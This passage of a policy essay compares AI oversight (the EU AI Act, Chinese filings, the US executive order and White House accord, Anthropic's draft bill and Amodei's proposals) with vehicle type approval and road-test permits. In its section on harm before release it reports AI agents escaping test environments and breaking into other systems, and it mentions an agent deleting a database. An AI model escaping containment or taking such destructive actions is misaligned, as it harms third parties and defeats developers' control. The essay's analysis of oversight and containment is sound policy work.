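Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

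None of this makes release depend on approval. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold, which may happen while the model is still in training, but it does not have to wait for the Commission's opinion before releasing the model. The power to recall a model is also less useful than the power to recall a car, because people keep cars for years. If an evaluation takes four months and the developer replaces the model after three, few people will still be using the model when the Commission reaches its conclusion.

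China comes closer to prior approval. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally needed a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, which in practice works as permission to launch. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit resembles the vehicle tests that penalise needless braking. The Chinese tests cover what a chatbot says, including about politics, and reveal little about how an agent would act with, for example, access to a bank account.

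### Voluntary commitments and draft laws in the United States

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish its framework for overseeing the most advanced AI models. The request is reasonable, because without a published text nobody outside the process can tell whether a review was strict. Carmakers, by comparison, can read the requirements that an authority will apply to them.

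On 29 September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to these:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
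- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet started. The team, the controls and the board committee roughly match those in a carmaker's safety management system, but no authority can refuse a certificate if they are poor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. However, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

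In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

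This bill is about catastrophes, whereas the invoice agent in the earlier example would have to misread credit notes for more than 40 years to cause a billion euros of damage.

Safety advocates found Anthropic's draft too weak even for catastrophes. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan, introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a licence, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the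 draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the part that overrides state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for considerably more. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

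- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, internal use or training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
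- Legislation would moderate how fast the whole industry's models advance.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a column in Axios.

The essay addresses two of the main complaints about the October draft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that testers would need a licence and that federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. The essay also returns to Amodei's June proposal for rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026). That agency approves each aircraft design before airlines may fly it, which is another kind of type approval.

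| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | Before what event | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle type approval | A public authority | A safety case, an audit of the company, and tests that the authority runs or witnesses | Sale | It can refuse or withdraw approval |
| AI Act: most listed high-risk uses | The provider | Its own documentation | Sale or first use | Nobody can refuse in advance, but authorities can act later |
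| AI Act: biometric systems without full use of harmonised standards | A notified body | An audit, the technical file and, if needed, tests | Sale or first use | It can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | The Commission | The developer's documents and the Commission's own evaluation | No fixed event | It can seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
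| White House accord | Each company | Internal controls, an external audit and a board review | No fixed event | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The department's case and the evaluators' findings | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The court can block the model |
| Amodei's November proposal | The government | Risk assessments and tests by agencies or licensed organisations | Training, internal use or release | It can block all three |

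If the authority does nothing, a vehicle without an approval also stays off the market, whereas under Anthropic's draft a model goes on sale unless the department wins in court. Amodei's proposal makes testing compulsory, but it too seems to allow a model to be sold unless the government decides to block it. An overworked agency therefore delays products under type approval but lets them through under the other two arrangements.

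### Arguments over approval

The basic case for approval is that competition rewards companies for releasing products early. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a few companies racing for customers and investors with hardly any rules is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei largely agrees on this point, writing that one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public. An approval requirement removes the advantage of skipping tests because every company has to wait. It also makes the developer produce the evidence, whereas an authority acting after release would have to find the problem itself.

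In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether frontier models suit approval regulation, which they define as a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments, as with new medicines. They see a poor fit in several respects: the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms, some harms could spread from one place to another, and many companies share the work of developing and using a model. They don't reject the idea, but suggest that governments first learn from other forms of regulation and improve their tests.

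These objections are much stronger for a general-purpose model than for a narrow agent. The invoice agent is a definable product with one named deployer, and an accountant can estimate what its mistakes cost. A frontier model has no clear product boundary, and an authority assessing whether it might help someone attack a power grid has no record of past cases to work from.

A later proposal, Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), would limit approval to the largest AI projects to make it workable. Developers would need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Salvador accepts that serious difficulties remain, including defining when a model is ready, running reliable experiments, and stopping developers from releasing models without permission.

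Reed and colleagues worry about rules that specify processes in detail. They argue that compliance with the AI Act tends to become box-ticking, because a regulator can verify that a company ran a test without judging whether the test was any good. They add that fixed requirements can be unsuitable for some products and can miss dangers nobody foresaw. Vehicle regulators have moved from fixed tests towards safety cases partly for similar reasons.

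David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The charge has some basis, since tests cost a small developer about as much as a large one, and Karpf describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race. But a rule can be good even if Anthropic benefits from it, and one that covers only frontier models would spare most small companies.

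Who chooses and pays the evaluators is better evidence of regulatory capture than who proposed the law, and by that measure the October draft looks worse than the November essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Carmakers also pay for their own tests, but an authority designates the testing organisation and can withdraw that status. Safety advocates share the concern about company influence and conclude that the regulator needs more power.

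Approval might also weaken the courts' role if judges treated a certificate as proof that a company had been careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and strongly agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. The position in vehicle law is much the same.

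### Years to write rules, months between models

Experts at the UN's World Forum began work on automated steering in 2015. The Forum adopted its rule on lane keeping in 2020 and the general rules for automated driving in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, followed that model with Mythos 5.1 in September, and had Mythos 5.2 by November. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay by Amodei, compares legislators trying to keep up with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

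Vehicle rules are a little more adaptable than the comparison suggests. A requirement to provide certain evidence can outlast the product that prompted it, and legislators can leave the details to a regulator. The European Commission rewrote its valet-parking rules in 2026 by amending its own regulation, without a new act of parliament. Anthropic's draft bill lacks this flexibility. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress overrides state laws, it should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

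The length of each review matters more than the time it took to write the rules. Mythos 5.2 came about two months after 5.1, so a 30-day review would have delayed each model but left it useful for a while. A 90-day review of 5.1 would have ended after 5.2 already existed. Evaluators who already work inside the company could save time because they would know the model before its training finished.

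Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would stop a company from using a new model to develop the next one until people had spent some time with it, but would not delay sales. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Voluntary waits will probably stay short, since a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead.

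### Harm before release and permits for road trials

Type approval controls what a company may sell, but AI agents have already done harm during testing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems, as in the attack on Hugging Face described earlier. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps before the end of the month.

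EU law may not cover such cases. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers consider them exempt as research. The AI Act excludes testing before a product reaches the market, unless it takes place "in real world conditions". The answer may therefore depend on whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the agent gets out of the test environment.

Carmakers face a similar problem, because they have to drive on public roads to gather the evidence for an approval. Some governments issue permits for this testing. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. It has required companies to carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent, train their test drivers and report collisions within ten days.

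In December 2016 Uber began testing automated cars in San Francisco without a permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. A permit requirement like California's might not have saved Herzberg, since it also relied on an attentive driver, but an authority would at least have known about the tests and set conditions for them.

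The AI Act has a comparable permit for the high-risk uses on its list. Under Article 60, a provider must submit a plan to a market surveillance authority before testing a system for one of these uses in the real world. In most countries, the provider may go ahead if the authority does not respond within 30 days. A test may normally last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six. Participants must generally consent, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The permit would cover a trial of the recruitment agent at a real company, but not a hacking test in a laboratory.

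A permit for dangerous laboratory tests could require a network with no route to the internet, a person who can cut off the agent at any moment, insurance for outsiders' losses, and a report within 24 hours of any escape. These conditions are fairly easy to specify. An examiner could check the network by trying to reach an outside server from the test machines. Enforcing the conditions would be manageable at the few companies that train frontier models, because inspectors could visit all of them. It would be far harder to enforce them against someone who runs the same tests at home on a downloaded model.

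### Approval by sector regulators

None of the American proposals would establish whether the invoice agent pays the right bills, but a financial regulator could. The accounting-software company may already need a licence, because EU law requires one for businesses that start payments from customers' accounts at other banks. Before granting the licence, the regulator reviews the company's capital, insurance, management and security. It could also test the agent with duplicate bills and unlabelled credit notes, so no new agency would be needed.

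Nannini and colleagues give a good reason to organise approval this way. They argue that an agent's legal position depends much more on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects than on its design, since most agents are built alike. A recruitment agent and a programming agent may use the same model, but their examiners need different knowledge to notice that the first ranks women lower or that the second has deleted a database.

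Sector regulators can also oversee the companies that develop the models. Reed and colleagues expect the United Kingdom to designate major AI providers as critical third parties to the financial system by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. A parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the same date. These could show whether many firms' agents, built on similar models, would all sell the same shares at once.

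The main drawback is that if ten regulators each examined the same model, they would repeat a lot of work. Reed and colleagues list the laws that an EU bank must follow when it uses AI for credit scoring, including data protection, consumer credit and equality law, and complain that these require incompatible assessments of the same system. Regulators could instead recognise one shared assessment of the model, covering weaknesses such as susceptibility to hidden instructions, and test only the agent built on it. Authorities already accept one another's results under the UN's 1958 Agreement, but this works because they first agreed on common requirements.

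Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want a uniform framework for setting the field-by-field limits on agency mentioned earlier. They compare their proposed pre-release tests to crash tests for cars. Insurers would charge more for agents that act more independently in sensitive work. Boddy and Joseph note that insurers once pushed for airbags. However, an insurer can price an agent's risk only if somebody has measured it.

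Sector approval suits general-purpose agents less well. A financial regulator could approve the payment function in OpenAI's Dots and let banks refuse payments from agents without that approval. A health regulator could do the same for access to medical records. But nobody licenses email, web browsing or disputes with a landlord, and no sector regulator would be responsible for what the functions do together. Sector regulators also would not examine whether the underlying model could break into a company's network. For that risk, an authority would have to examine the model itself, as Amodei proposes, and do so before the developer starts using it internally.
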